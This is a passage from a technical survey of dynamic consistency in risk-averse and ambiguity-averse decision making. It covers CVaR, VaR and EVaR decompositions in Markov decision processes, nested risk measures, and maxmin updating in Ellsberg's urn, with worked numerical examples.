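Their results leave open whether every history-dependent plan has a level-based counterpart that the recursion evaluates correctly for a given λ. If so, an algorithm might find the best plan by searching only those counterparts.

### Why the method works for Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level λ is the highest amount z such that the agent's total falls below z with probability at most λ. It has a similar decomposition,

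VaR_λ(X) = sup over ζ of min over s of VaR_{λζ(s)/p(s)}(X | s),

with the same limits on ζ. Here ζ divides the permitted probability of falling short among the states. The agent wants the division that guarantees the highest amount, so the formula has a supremum where CVaR has a minimum. Choosing a policy and choosing ζ are now both maximisations, and their order does not matter. The agent can then choose the best action in each state separately, because its action in one state does not affect the others.

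In the problem worth 0, let λ be 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action in state 1, its total falls below 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so its VaR is 10. If it takes the safe action, its total falls below 10 with probability 0.5, so its VaR is 0. The decomposition finds the better plan by giving state 1 a level of 0.4 and state 2 a level of 0.2. At these levels, the VaR is 100 for the risky action in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and the lower of these is 10.

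The VaR agent is dynamically inconsistent even with an exact algorithm. If it reaches state 1 and reapplies VaR at λ = 0.3, it values the risky action at −50 and the safe one at 0, so it abandons the plan. It carries out the plan only if it keeps using the level of 0.4 that came from comparing whole plans. VaR also ignores how bad the shortfalls are, so the agent would choose the same plan if the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50.

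Xiaocheng Li and colleagues published a closely related method for quantiles in 2022. Hau and colleagues correct its treatment of cases where a quantile is not unique. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, for example, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li and colleagues said they were maximising the lowest quantile, but their equations calculate the highest, which is VaR. Maximising the lowest requires the total permitted probability of falling short to be strictly below λ.

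### Which published claims fall

The counterexample contradicts Chow and co-authors' theorems that their algorithm finds the best CVaR and a policy that achieves it. It also contradicts the claim that a faster version, which Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek published in 2019, is optimal. Other researchers had used the result for safety analysis and for planning the motion of automated vehicles, or had extended it without proof to agents that learn about their environment as they act. These methods may still produce good plans, but they are no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

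Ni and Lai's 2022 risk-level decomposition for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) fails more seriously, because it can give the wrong value even when the agent has no choices to make. EVaR is also a worst-case mean, but it limits a distribution's overall divergence from the true one instead of the probability of each outcome. Hau and colleagues test the decomposition on a problem in which the agent receives 1 or 0 with equal probability. At λ = 0.75, it gives one third, whereas the true EVaR is about 0.14. They prove a corrected formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but using it to choose a policy leads to the same exchange problem as with CVaR.

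Pflug and Pichler's formula still holds, because they stated it only for evaluating a fixed plan. The counterexample also does not affect methods that track accumulated reward, since those maximise over both the policy and the threshold. Benyamine and colleagues cite Chow and co-authors' paper as an example of making a risk-averse problem tractable by enlarging the state. Enlarging the state is a sound idea in general, but whether it gives the right answer depends on what the agent adds.

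### A new objective for the same algorithm

Eugene Feinberg and Rui Ding also claimed to optimise CVaR by tracking the risk level, in a paper they have since revised and retitled *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (2022). In the March 2026 version, they accept that Chow and co-authors' recursion gives only a bound on the best CVaR. They define a new objective, dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), for which the recursion gives the correct optimum, and provide an algorithm that constructs an optimal policy.

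Feinberg and Ding describe the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent, Nature, that chooses the reweightings. The ordinary CVaR of a fixed plan is the agent's expected result when Nature responds to that plan as harmfully as possible, which may require Nature to know what the agent will do later. DCVaR instead restricts Nature to optimal strategies for a game in which the agent can respond to the current level. Nature then prepares for an agent that plays this game well, rather than for the plan the agent actually follows.

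Feinberg and Ding consider DCVaR a more natural objective than CVaR and describe it as time-consistent. But it does not measure how bad the worst share of a plan's outcomes is. In the problem worth 0, Nature's optimal choice is ζ = 0.6, where both plans score 4, so DCVaR treats them as equally good although their CVaRs are 0 and −14. A bank that cares about its average loss in the worst half of cases would have good reason to distinguish between them.

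Such a bank can still use DCVaR as an upper limit on the CVaR of any plan. If the recursion gives 15 and the bank finds a plan whose actual CVaR is 15, as in the coin example, no plan can do better. If the recursion gives 4 and the best known plan has a CVaR of 0, the bank cannot tell from these numbers alone whether a better plan exists.

Feinberg and Ding also relate their objective to nested CVaR, which they interpret as DCVaR with the risk level held fixed at every stage.

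## Nested risk measures and the extra caution they bring

A nested CVaR agent keeps λ fixed and, at each stage, applies CVaR to the value of the next stage instead of to the total reward. It can always find a plan it will not want to abandon, without tracking a running total or a changing risk level. But the value it gives a plan can be far from the CVaR of the plan's total reward, and it is often much more cautious than a static CVaR agent with the same λ.

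### Valuing one stage at a time

Let ρ be a rule, such as CVaR, that converts a random amount into the sure amount the agent considers equally good. With n steps left in state x, the nested value is

Vₙ(x) = max over a of ρ( r(x, a, y) + Vₙ₋₁(y) ), with V₀(x) = 0,

where y is the random next state. For a fixed plan with three steps, this gives ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃))), where each inner ρ uses the information available at that step.

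The rule needs two properties, and CVaR has both. Raising some outcomes without lowering any must never reduce the value, and adding a constant c to every outcome must raise the value by c.

The first property makes the agent consistent. Suppose that, at any point a plan can reach, the agent switches to a continuation it values more highly there. One step earlier, this raises one of the amounts to which the agent applies ρ and leaves the others unchanged, so the value there cannot fall. The same argument applies at each earlier step, so the value of the whole plan cannot fall either. The recursion picks the best continuation at every point, so the plan it produces is best at the start and at every later point.

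In a Markov decision process, this plan depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. With one step left, the state and action determine the distribution of the reward, so the best action depends only on the state. If Vₙ₋₁ depends only on the state, the same reasoning applies with n steps left. Past rewards add the same sure amount to every option, so by the second property they don't change the ranking.

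The proof covers the plan that the recursion produces, but other plans may tie with it at the start. Suppose λ = 0.5, and a fair coin pays nothing on tails and offers a choice between 5 and 10 on heads. Tails is the worst half of the outcomes, so planning to take the 5 and planning to take the 10 are both worth 0. After heads, the agent prefers the 10. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that an optimal policy can fail in this way when the measure at some stage is unaffected by certain improvements. The recursion avoids the problem because it selects the 10.

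Philippe Artzner and co-authors brought dynamic consistency into the study of risk measures in 2007, according to *Dynamic consistency for stochastic optimal control problems*. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (2008), Alexander Shapiro proposed that whether a policy is optimal in a given state should not depend on states that can no longer occur, which builds consequentialism into the definition. Andrzej Ruszczyński then derived the recursion for finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon Markov decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), and adapted the standard solution methods to it.

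### Ten coin flips

An agent wins or loses 1 on each of ten fair coin flips and has no choices to make. At λ = 0.5, the static CVaR of the total is the average over the worse half of the results, about −2.46. Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the last flip, whose worse half is a loss of 1. The flip before it also has a loss of 1 as its worse half, and the remaining flip is worth −1 either way, so two flips are worth −2. Repeating this step gives −10 for all ten flips.

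A total of −10 requires ten losses in a row, which has a probability of 1/1024. The nested agent would accept a sure loss of 9 to avoid the flips, even though it would lose at most 8 in the other 1,023 cases.

A milder level at each stage brings the nested value close to the static value only for a given number of flips. At λ = 0.8, the nested agent values each flip at −0.25 and ten flips at −2.5, close to the static value at λ = 0.5. For a hundred flips, the static value at λ = 0.5 is about −8, while the nested value at λ = 0.8 is −25. The gap grows because the nested agent deducts something for every flip before gains and losses can partly cancel in the total.

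The same caution can leave the agent worse off when it has choices. In the earlier coin example, the agent takes the sure 10 whatever the coin paid, so its static CVaR is 10 when it could have been 15.

Nesting does not always make CVaR more cautious, though. Suppose a fair coin pays 50 on heads, and tails leads to a draw that pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 100 with probability 0.75. At λ = 0.5, the worst half of all outcomes consists of all the 0s and some of the 50s, with a mean of 37.5. The nested agent values the draw after tails at 50, because the worse half of that draw contains equal shares of 0 and 100. Both branches are then worth 50, so the whole plan is too. The nested value is higher because averaging within the tails branch first lets some of the 100s offset the 0s, although no 100 is in the worst half overall.

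The nested agent's valuation also depends on whether the results are revealed together or one by one. If a machine flips all ten coins at once and shows only the total, the agent faces a single stage and values the gamble at −2.46. It would therefore choose the machine over a certain loss of 5, but it would choose that certain loss over watching the flips one by one. The total has the same distribution either way, so the agent's preferences violate reduction.

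### An opponent at every transition

Using the worst-case form of CVaR at each stage turns the recursion into

Vₙ(x) = max over a of min over q′ of Σ_y q′(y) · [ r(x, a, y) + Vₙ₋₁(y) ],

where q′(y) ≤ q(y | x, a)/λ for every y. The nested agent thus maximises its expected total reward against an opponent who sees each action and then changes the probabilities of the next state within this limit. Other coherent measures lead to the same game with different limits. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, credit Takayuki Osogami and, separately, Bäuerle and Glauner with connecting such measures to robust decision processes, in which the agent prepares for the worst transition probabilities in some set.

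The game explains the result of the ten flips. In static CVaR at λ = 0.5, the opponent can at most double the probability of any complete history. In nested CVaR, it can double the probability of a loss at every flip, which multiplies the probability of ten losses by 2¹⁰ = 1024 and makes them certain. The opponent's choice at one step of the nested game never restricts its choices at another. A set of priors with this property is called rectangular, and maxmin over such a set is also dynamically consistent.

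An engineer who distrusts a robot's transition probabilities at every step may want this protection. It is harder to justify for coins the agent knows are fair, because the agent then prepares for a series of distorted probabilities it does not believe in.

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) applies a nested risk measure to an agent's uncertainty about fixed but unknown parameters. The agent updates its probability distribution over those parameters after each observation. Its best action depends on that distribution as well as on the state, but it doesn't need to remember past rewards.

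### Which measures depend only on the distribution

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that few measures can be consistent without giving up reduction. They consider bounded payoffs and an unlimited sequence of stages, each with its own independent, continuous random draw. They assume the following:

- A payoff of zero is worth zero, a payoff that is never lower is never worth less, and an amount already known adds exactly itself to the value.
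- At the start, two payoffs with the same distribution have the same value.
- The value of a payoff at the start equals the value at the start of the random amount that the payoff will be worth at any later stage.
- A payoff that loses a fixed amount with positive probability, and otherwise pays nothing, is worth less than zero.

The third assumption expresses consistency. It comes with the condition that the value at a later stage depends only on what can still happen, which is consequentialism. Under these assumptions, the value of X at stage t must be

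−(1/γ) · ln E[ exp(−γX) | what the agent knows at t ]

for some number γ, including the limits γ = 0, which gives the mean, and γ = ∞, which gives the worst case. For γ above zero, the agent maximises expected utility with u(x) = −exp(−γx). Only the two limiting cases are coherent, so CVaR with λ strictly between 0 and 1 cannot meet all the assumptions. Static CVaR fails the third and nested CVaR the second.

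Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version in which adding a known amount to the payoff need not raise its value by exactly that amount. They require instead that any improvement with positive probability raises the value, that the value changes continuously with the payoff, and that a bet to win or lose the same small amount is unattractive if the chance of losing is high enough. The agent must then maximise expected utility, and the utility function can be any continuous, strictly increasing one. This result agrees with Hammond's theorem but does not require principles that hold in every possible tree. One sequence of stages is enough, because its random draws can produce any given distribution in many ways.

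Convex risk measures never penalise diversification. *Spatial Risk Measures* proves, under mild conditions, that such a measure must have the exponential form if it depends only on the distribution and is consistent with just one intermediate stage of information.

The proof of the exponential result uses a series of tiny bets. The agent is offered a fair bet to win or lose ε, plus just enough compensation to make it indifferent to taking the bet. Because the agent values a payoff only by its distribution, the same compensation works at every later stage. By consistency, the agent is then indifferent to any series of these compensated bets that ends by a fixed date, whatever rule it uses to stop. With suitable stopping rules, such a series can approximate the distribution of any bounded payoff, so the agent's attitude to tiny bets determines how it values everything else.

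Exponential utility requires compensation of about γε²/2 for a tiny bet, whereas CVaR at λ = 0.5 requires the full ε. This matters when the same overall risk comes in smaller pieces. Each row below describes a series of fair flips whose total has a variance of 10:

| Flips | Static CVaR, λ = 0.5 | Nested CVaR, λ = 0.5 | Exponential utility, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flips of ±1 | −2.46 | −10 | −2.40 |
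| 40 flips of ±0.5 | −2.51 | −20 | −2.47 |
| 1,000 flips of ±0.1 | −2.52 | −100 | −2.50 |

A trader who uses nested CVaR with the same λ at every stage will therefore become more cautious when switching from daily to hourly decisions, even if the market has not changed. Exponential utility avoids this, but the caution it produces grows faster than the stakes. With flips of ±10 instead of ±1, the static CVaR of ten flips falls in proportion, from −2.46 to −24.6, while the exponential value falls from −2.40 to about −86.

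The exponential form is special because its static and nested values coincide, and the opponent's game shows why. The opponent may choose any probabilities, but incurs a penalty of 1/γ times their relative entropy, which measures how far they are from the original ones. The relative entropy of a whole history is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps, so an opponent who changes one transition at a time incurs the same total penalty as one who changes the probabilities of complete histories.

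### Planned and implemented portfolios

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, argue that an investor should judge a plan by whether they will carry it out. In their example, an investor starts with 1 and can divide it between a safe asset that keeps its value and a risky one that doubles or halves in value with equal probability. The investor can change the division after the first of two periods. A plan's score is half the mean of final wealth plus half its CVaR at λ = 0.05, which here is the lowest possible final wealth.

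The best plan puts half the money in the risky asset. After a good first period, the investor has 1.5 and puts it all in the risky asset. After a bad one, the investor has 0.75 and puts it all in the safe asset. Final wealth is 3 with probability 0.25 and 0.75 otherwise, so the score is 1.031. Taking the risk after a good first period raises the mean without lowering the worst result, because the investor already ends with 0.75 after a bad first period.

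After a good first period, an investor who applies the criterion afresh scores the risky asset at half of 1.875 plus half of 0.75, or about 1.31. The safe asset scores 1.5, so the investor abandons the plan. A nested investor applies the same half-and-half rule at each stage and never buys the risky asset:

| Investor | Risky share, first period | After a good period | After a bad period | Score at the start |
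|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | half | all | none | 1.031 |
| Naive | half | none | none | 0.938 |
| Nested | none | none | none | 1.000 |

The naive investor does worse than one who leaves all the money in the safe asset, because it takes a risk in the first period to set up an opportunity that it then refuses. A sophisticated investor would foresee this refusal and, like the nested investor, buy nothing risky.

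Rudloff and colleagues measure the gap as the percentage by which the naive investor's score falls short of the planned score. The gap is 9.09% here and about 28% with the same weights over ten periods. If the investor puts a weight of 0.8 on CVaR, the gap is zero for two or three periods but about 68% for ten. At a weight of 0.3, it shrinks from 2.6% for two periods to 0.08% for ten. There is no gap if the investor cares only about the mean. In this example, there is also none if the investor cares only about CVaR, because the investor then always invests safely.

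These figures are a good argument against planning with a static measure and then reapplying it later. They give no reason to prefer the nested investor to the resolute one, who has no gap and gets the highest score. Rudloff and colleagues object that, to stick to the plan after a good first period, the resolute investor must act as if risk no longer mattered, because of a loss that can no longer happen. In their view, the criterion the investor then follows makes no economic sense.

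Rudloff and colleagues also observe that practitioners tend to prefer static objectives because a nested one has no direct interpretation. To address this, they prove that a nested objective can be read as a chain of certainty equivalents. At the last decision, the investor finds the sure amount it would accept in place of its random final wealth. One period earlier, it treats these amounts as the possible values of its portfolio and finds the sure amount it would accept in place of that random value.

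This interpretation gives each step a clear meaning, and the final number is a price at which the investor would sell. But it is not a reason to accept that price. In the ten-flip example, each of the ten steps looks reasonable to an agent with λ = 0.5, but together they lead to −10. Someone who finds −10 absurd will conclude that the agent should not repeat the step ten times.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

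*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR as ways people or animals might plan. A fixed agent reapplies the same λ to the remaining outcomes at every decision. A precommitted agent maximises the CVaR of the total as seen from the start and keeps to that plan, as a resolute agent would.

In their first example, λ is 0.1. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a gamble that yields 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. In that choice, one option yields 0 and the other yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

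Viewed from the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is everything that follows the second choice. Planning the risky option gives a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and planning the safe one gives 0. The precommitted agent and the fixed agent both plan to take the risky option, and the precommitted agent does. At the second choice, the fixed agent considers only the worst tenth of what remains, where the risky option is worth −2, so it switches to the safe option, which is worth 0.

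Gagne and Dayan then add an unlikely loss. Whichever option the agent takes at the second choice, it now moves with probability 0.1 to a state that leads with probability 0.1 to another state, where it loses 5 with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, this loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and lowers the static CVaR of the plan with the safe second option only from 0 to −0.005. The nested agent, however, values each state on the way to the loss at −5, because the bad branch makes up exactly the worst tenth of outcomes at every stage. It therefore accepts the sure loss of 4 at the start.

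Their second example is a simulated grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling in costs 15. Each move can slip downward, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At λ = 0.18, the three agents start in the top left corner and behave differently:

- The precommitted agent heads right from every position, even next to the pit.
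- The fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row.
- The nested agent leaves on the left at once.

The precommitted agent would have gone left if it had started next to the pit with λ = 0.18. When it reaches that spot under its original plan, it continues to the right, because slipping was already among the plan's bad cases and giving up would make the average of those cases worse. Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted agent's policy with the recursion of Chow and co-authors, which can overestimate CVaR and miss the best plan. The example therefore illustrates how the three agents differ but does not show that this policy has the highest possible CVaR.

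Neither example shows which of the agents people resemble. Gagne and Dayan also fitted the models to the choices of 792 people in a simpler two-stage task, but all three versions of CVaR gave equivalent results in that task.

### The case for each objective

The main argument for a nested measure is that the agent doesn't have to commit to a plan in advance. If a new manager takes over a fund halfway through the year, they can continue with the best nested plan from the fund's current position, without knowing what it earned before or which outcomes its founder feared. The calculation is also much simpler, because it uses the original states and needs no search over thresholds.

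Supporters of precommitment argue that it optimizes the objective the decision maker cares about. If a regulator asks for the average loss in the worst 5% of years, the answer depends on the distribution of the yearly total, and a nested measure does not give it. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* reports the view that static objectives are easier to specify and closer to how people judge whether a final outcome is acceptable. Nested measures require the decision maker to choose a one-step measure for every period and state, and critics doubt that anyone can explain or justify those choices.

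How hard it is to commit to a plan depends on who carries it out. A program that executes a stored policy will not reconsider it, so a designer who cares about the total has little reason to accept the extra caution of a nested measure. A committee that meets every month can reopen any decision, and its members may never carry out the later steps of a precommitted plan. Optimizing a nested measure gives them a plan they can expect to follow, but they should check the measure's value against the distribution of the total before relying on it.

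### Choosing the later criterion to fit the policy

Whether a policy is consistent depends on how the agent evaluates it later. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) calls the basic principle rather vague because it leaves open which criterion applies at each later stage. Shapiro and Li use this freedom to construct measures under which a given policy is consistent.

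Restated for rewards, they assume that no rival policy is certain to earn more than the given policy at any single step. For each rival, there must be some set of next states, with positive probability, in which the rival's reward for that step is no higher. Their new measure works as follows:

1. It subtracts the given policy's own reward for the step from the amount under evaluation.
2. It evaluates the difference separately on each rival's unfavourable set of next states, using an ordinary risk measure such as CVaR or VaR.
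3. It takes the lowest of these values.

The given policy always scores zero, because the measure subtracts that policy's reward from itself. A rival policy scores zero or less on its own unfavourable set, so its lowest score cannot be above zero. By backward induction, no rival can score higher than the given policy at any stage.

In the coin example, the construction supports the plan with a static CVaR of 15, in which the agent gambles on 0 or 30 after losing the toss. The sure 10 yields 20 less than the gamble when the gamble wins, so it scores −20 and the gamble scores 0. But the construction would equally support each of the other three plans, because neither option is certain to beat the other.

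It can even support a policy that is worse in every case. Suppose the agent can either pay 1 now, or pay nothing now and lose 100 at the next step. Paying nothing meets the assumption because the assumption compares only the current step's rewards. At the next step, the measure subtracts out the loss of 100 because the given policy incurs it, so paying nothing scores zero and paying 1 scores −1.

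Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the chosen policy and on more than the distribution of rewards. An agent cannot use such a measure to decide what to do, because it needs a policy before it can construct the measure.

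## Worst-case choice over a set of priors

The maxmin agent that bet on the three firms had to reverse one of its plans. Such reversals happen because the worst prior for a whole plan may not be the worst for the rest of it after the agent receives some news.

The standard example uses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent with linear utility draws one ball and first learns whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is right.

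The agent knows that red has probability 1/3. Black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − b. At the start, the agent values its two plans as follows.

- If it plans to bet on black, it wins with any black or yellow ball. There are 60 of these, so the plan is worth 2/3 under every prior.
- If it plans to bet on red, it wins unless the ball is black. This has probability 1 − b, which may be as low as 1/3.

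The agent therefore plans to bet on black. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The urn may contain no black balls, so the bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case. The bet on red is worth 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent switches to red.

Before the news, the prize for yellow protects the plan to bet on black, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones and the agent wins with either. The news removes that protection. If yellow pays nothing, the bet on black never has this protection, so the agent bets on red both before and after the news.

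The agent could instead use maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. Here only b = 2/3 remains, so black is twice as likely as red and the agent carries out its plan to bet on black. But in the version where yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on red, so it now reverses its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that all the established updating rules lead to a reversal in at least one of the two versions.

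### Splitting the worst case into stages

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) characterises the maxmin agents that never reverse their plans when information arrives in a given order, represented by a tree of events. These are again the agents whose set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of its one-step and conditional probabilities for that tree.

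Their theorem concerns an agent that satisfies five axioms:

- Its preferences at a node depend only on what it knows there and on what can still happen.
- At every node, its preferences have the maxmin form.
- It ranks lotteries with known probabilities in the same way at all times and in all states.
- If two plans give the same result now, and one is at least as good at every node that could come next, that plan is at least as good now. It is strictly better now if it is strictly better at some node that the agent considers possible.
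- The agent considers every event in the tree possible.

The first axiom is consequentialism and the fourth is dynamic consistency. An agent satisfies all five axioms exactly when it ranks plans by their lowest expected discounted utility over a closed, convex and rectangular set of priors, and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Each prior must also give every event a positive probability.

To see why rectangularity prevents reversals, suppose the agent will learn whether E or F has occurred. Under any prior p, a plan with final outcome X has expected utility

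E_p[u(X)] = p(E) · E_p[u(X) | E] + p(F) · E_p[u(X) | F].

In an arbitrary set, the prior with the lowest expectation after E may have a high one after F, or it may make E unlikely. The worst prior for the plan is then a compromise. In a rectangular set, the probabilities of E and F, the probabilities within E and the probabilities within F can come from three different priors. Each part can therefore be as bad as the set allows:

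min over p of E_p[u(X)] = min over m of { m(E) · V_E + m(F) · V_F },

where m is a prior's probabilities for E and F alone, and V_E and V_F are the lowest conditional expectations after each event. The later stages affect the plan's value only through V_E and V_F. As with nested risk measures, a better continuation after E can therefore never lower the value of the whole plan.

Conversely, a consistent maxmin agent must have a rectangular set of priors. Consistency requires the value of a plan to be an increasing function of V_E and V_F, and Epstein and Schneider show that this function is itself a minimum over probabilities of E and F. The agent therefore ranks plans as if it used the rectangular set built from its beliefs at each stage. A maxmin ranking determines its closed convex set of priors uniquely, so the agent's own set must be that rectangular one.

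### The cost in Ellsberg's urn

The set of priors for the urn is not rectangular. The probability that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability of red given that it is not yellow. The product of these two probabilities is 1/3 for every prior in the set, because the agent knows how many red balls there are.

The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one also includes every other combination. It pairs a 1/3 chance of "not yellow" with a 1/3 chance of red after that news, so red can have a probability of 1/9. It also pairs 1 with 1, so red can be certain. The lowest winning probabilities for four simple bets change as follows:

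| Bet wins on | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

An agent with the rectangular set plans to bet on red when yellow pays 1, and sticks to that plan. But it no longer has the well-known Ellsberg preference for betting on black or yellow over red or yellow. It even considers the bet on black or yellow worthless, although it knows that 60 of the 90 balls win.

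These figures are extreme because the agent allows for an urn with no black balls or no yellow ones, which the theorem's last axiom rules out. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower set, in which the color corresponding to black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. In the enlarged set, the probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9. The worst-case value of the bet on black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 4/9, while that of the bet on red or yellow stays at 1/2, so the Ellsberg preference still disappears.

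The enlargement depends on what the agent will learn first. With the same urn and prizes, if the agent were instead going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the bet on black or yellow would keep its value of 2/3.

### When a rectangular set is reasonable

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn. They argue that the problem arises only when people have strong intuitions about bets that the next piece of news may not settle, such as the bet on black or yellow. Rectangularity does not restrict what an agent believes about the next step, and in much of finance and macroeconomics it is natural to describe beliefs one step at a time.

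For example, suppose a price moves up or down by 1 each day, and an investor thinks the probability of a rise is always between 0.4 and 0.6. If the investor also thinks this probability may change from day to day in any way within those limits, their set of priors is already rectangular, so they don't have to add any prior they consider impossible.

Epstein and Schneider have a second reply for an agent whose initial set is not rectangular. They distinguish the probability models that the agent considers possible from the priors that represent its choices. The set of priors also reflects how the agent reasons, including its use of backward induction, so it may contain priors that the agent doesn't consider possible. An agent could know that a third of the balls are red and still choose as if the proportion might be a ninth.

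This answers the objection that the agent has false beliefs, but the agent still makes odd choices. With the rectangular set in the table, it would trade the bet on black or yellow for a sure payment of 0.01.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend the enlargement with a different urn. It holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on blue or yellow wins with probability 1/2. The agent will first learn whether the ball is red or blue, or instead yellow or pink. After either answer, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so a maxmin agent would then prefer a sure payoff of 0.4. Dynamic consistency requires it to prefer the sure 0.4 at the start as well, even though the evidence makes the bet worth 0.5.

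Ceron and Vergopoulos conclude that the evidence does not reflect an ambiguity the bet will have later. They give axioms under which a cautious agent bases its choices on the smallest rectangular set containing the priors its evidence allows. But the later ambiguities cancel exactly, because any urn with fewer blue balls has that many more yellow ones. An agent that holds the bet to the end would give up 0.1 to avoid an ambiguity that never affects its overall chance of winning.

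Ceron and Vergopoulos also quote an objection by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who argue that a theory of updating should also cover slightly different orders of information, not only the situations where it gives the desired results.

Rectangularity is also awkward for an agent that wants to learn about a fixed unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which. Either way, heads followed by tails and tails followed by heads each have probability 0.24. If the agent sees the flips one at a time, the rectangular set also contains a prior in which heads has probability 0.6 on the first flip and 0.4 on the second. Under that prior, heads followed by tails has probability 0.36, and tails followed by heads has probability 0.16.

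Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, makes this point more generally. Statisticians who learn from repeated observations usually assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, but a consequentialist agent with multiple priors cannot assume this under each of its priors. Knox therefore drops consequentialism. His investor's preferences are consistent across the possible values of the unknown quantity instead of across the news that arrives over time. This allows a wider class of sets of priors, which he calls prismatic.

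A rectangular set therefore suits an agent whose ignorance at each step is unrelated to its ignorance at the other steps. It is a poor fit for Ellsberg's urn, where a single unknown number determines both the chance of yellow and the chance of red after "not yellow".

### Updating to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and chooses them so that its original plan remains best. The version of their rule that discards the fewest priors works in three steps:

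1. The agent finds the priors under which its planned action is at least as good as every available alternative that would have paid the same on the branch that did not occur.
2. It calculates the value of the planned action under each of these priors after the news, and notes the lowest.
3. It keeps every prior under which the planned action is worth at least that much, and updates those priors by Bayes' rule.

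Suppose yellow pays 1, so the agent plans to bet on black. In the first step it finds the priors under which black is at least as likely as red. The lowest value of the planned bet under these is 1/2, so the agent keeps the priors that give black at least that probability after the news. In the version where yellow pays nothing, it plans to bet on red and keeps the opposite half of its priors:

| Yellow pays | Plan | Probability of red after "not yellow" | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
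|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | Black | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent carries out its plan in both versions, and it has Ellsberg's preferences at the start. But it draws different conclusions about the same urn from the same news, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid.

The two ranges share one value, 1/2. An agent that always gave red and black equal probability after the news would be indifferent between them, so it would never have to reverse either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this possibility by adding a third option. In this urn example, suppose the third option pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black, and yellow pays what it did before. The best plans are still to bet on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays 1. To prefer its planned bet to a sure 0.6 after the news, the agent must give red a probability of at least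 0.6 in the first version and at most 0.4 in the second, so no single belief works for both.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this dependence is unavoidable. If an agent has maxmin preferences after the news and the same utility function as before, no updating rule that ignores the options that were available can protect its plan in every problem, even if the rule takes account of which plan the agent chose. For expected-utility agents, Bayes' rule always protects the plan, and it is the only rule that does so while ignoring the available options.

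The consistency requirement is also deliberately weak. It applies only to the plan the agent chose, not to its ranking of the plans it rejected. If the agent must also preserve that ranking, no updating rule of this kind exists.

When the set of priors is rectangular for the news in question, the three-step rule keeps every prior and agrees with Epstein and Schneider's rule. When it is not, Epstein and Schneider would enlarge the set at the start, while Hanany and Klibanoff would shrink it later.

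Epstein and Schneider had already objected to this kind of dependence in the robust control model of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the agent's later priors also depend on its original plan. They describe a consumer in two situations that differ only in the prices on a branch that did not occur. The consumer has the same current wealth and faces the same prices from now on, yet chooses differently in the two situations.

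The same objection applies to Hanany and Klibanoff's agent. To say how likely the ball was to be red, it would first have to recall what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. Its later priors are therefore hard to interpret as beliefs about the urn, and make more sense as a resolute agent's way of representing its reasons for keeping to the plan. The rule protects only a plan that was best at the start, so it is at least more demanding than Shapiro and Li's construction, which could justify almost any policy.

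Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's later infra-Bayesian update also takes account of unrealised branches. It attaches to each prior the utility that the agent expected from those branches under that prior. In the urn, after the agent learns "not yellow", a prior that makes yellow likely carries a large bonus from the yellow branch, so betting on black still scores 2/3 in the worst case and betting on red only 1/3.

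### An agent that foresees its switch to red

A sophisticated agent that updates every prior knows from the start that it will bet on red. Before the agent learns anything, Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, offers it a safe alternative that pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black, and the same as before if it is yellow.

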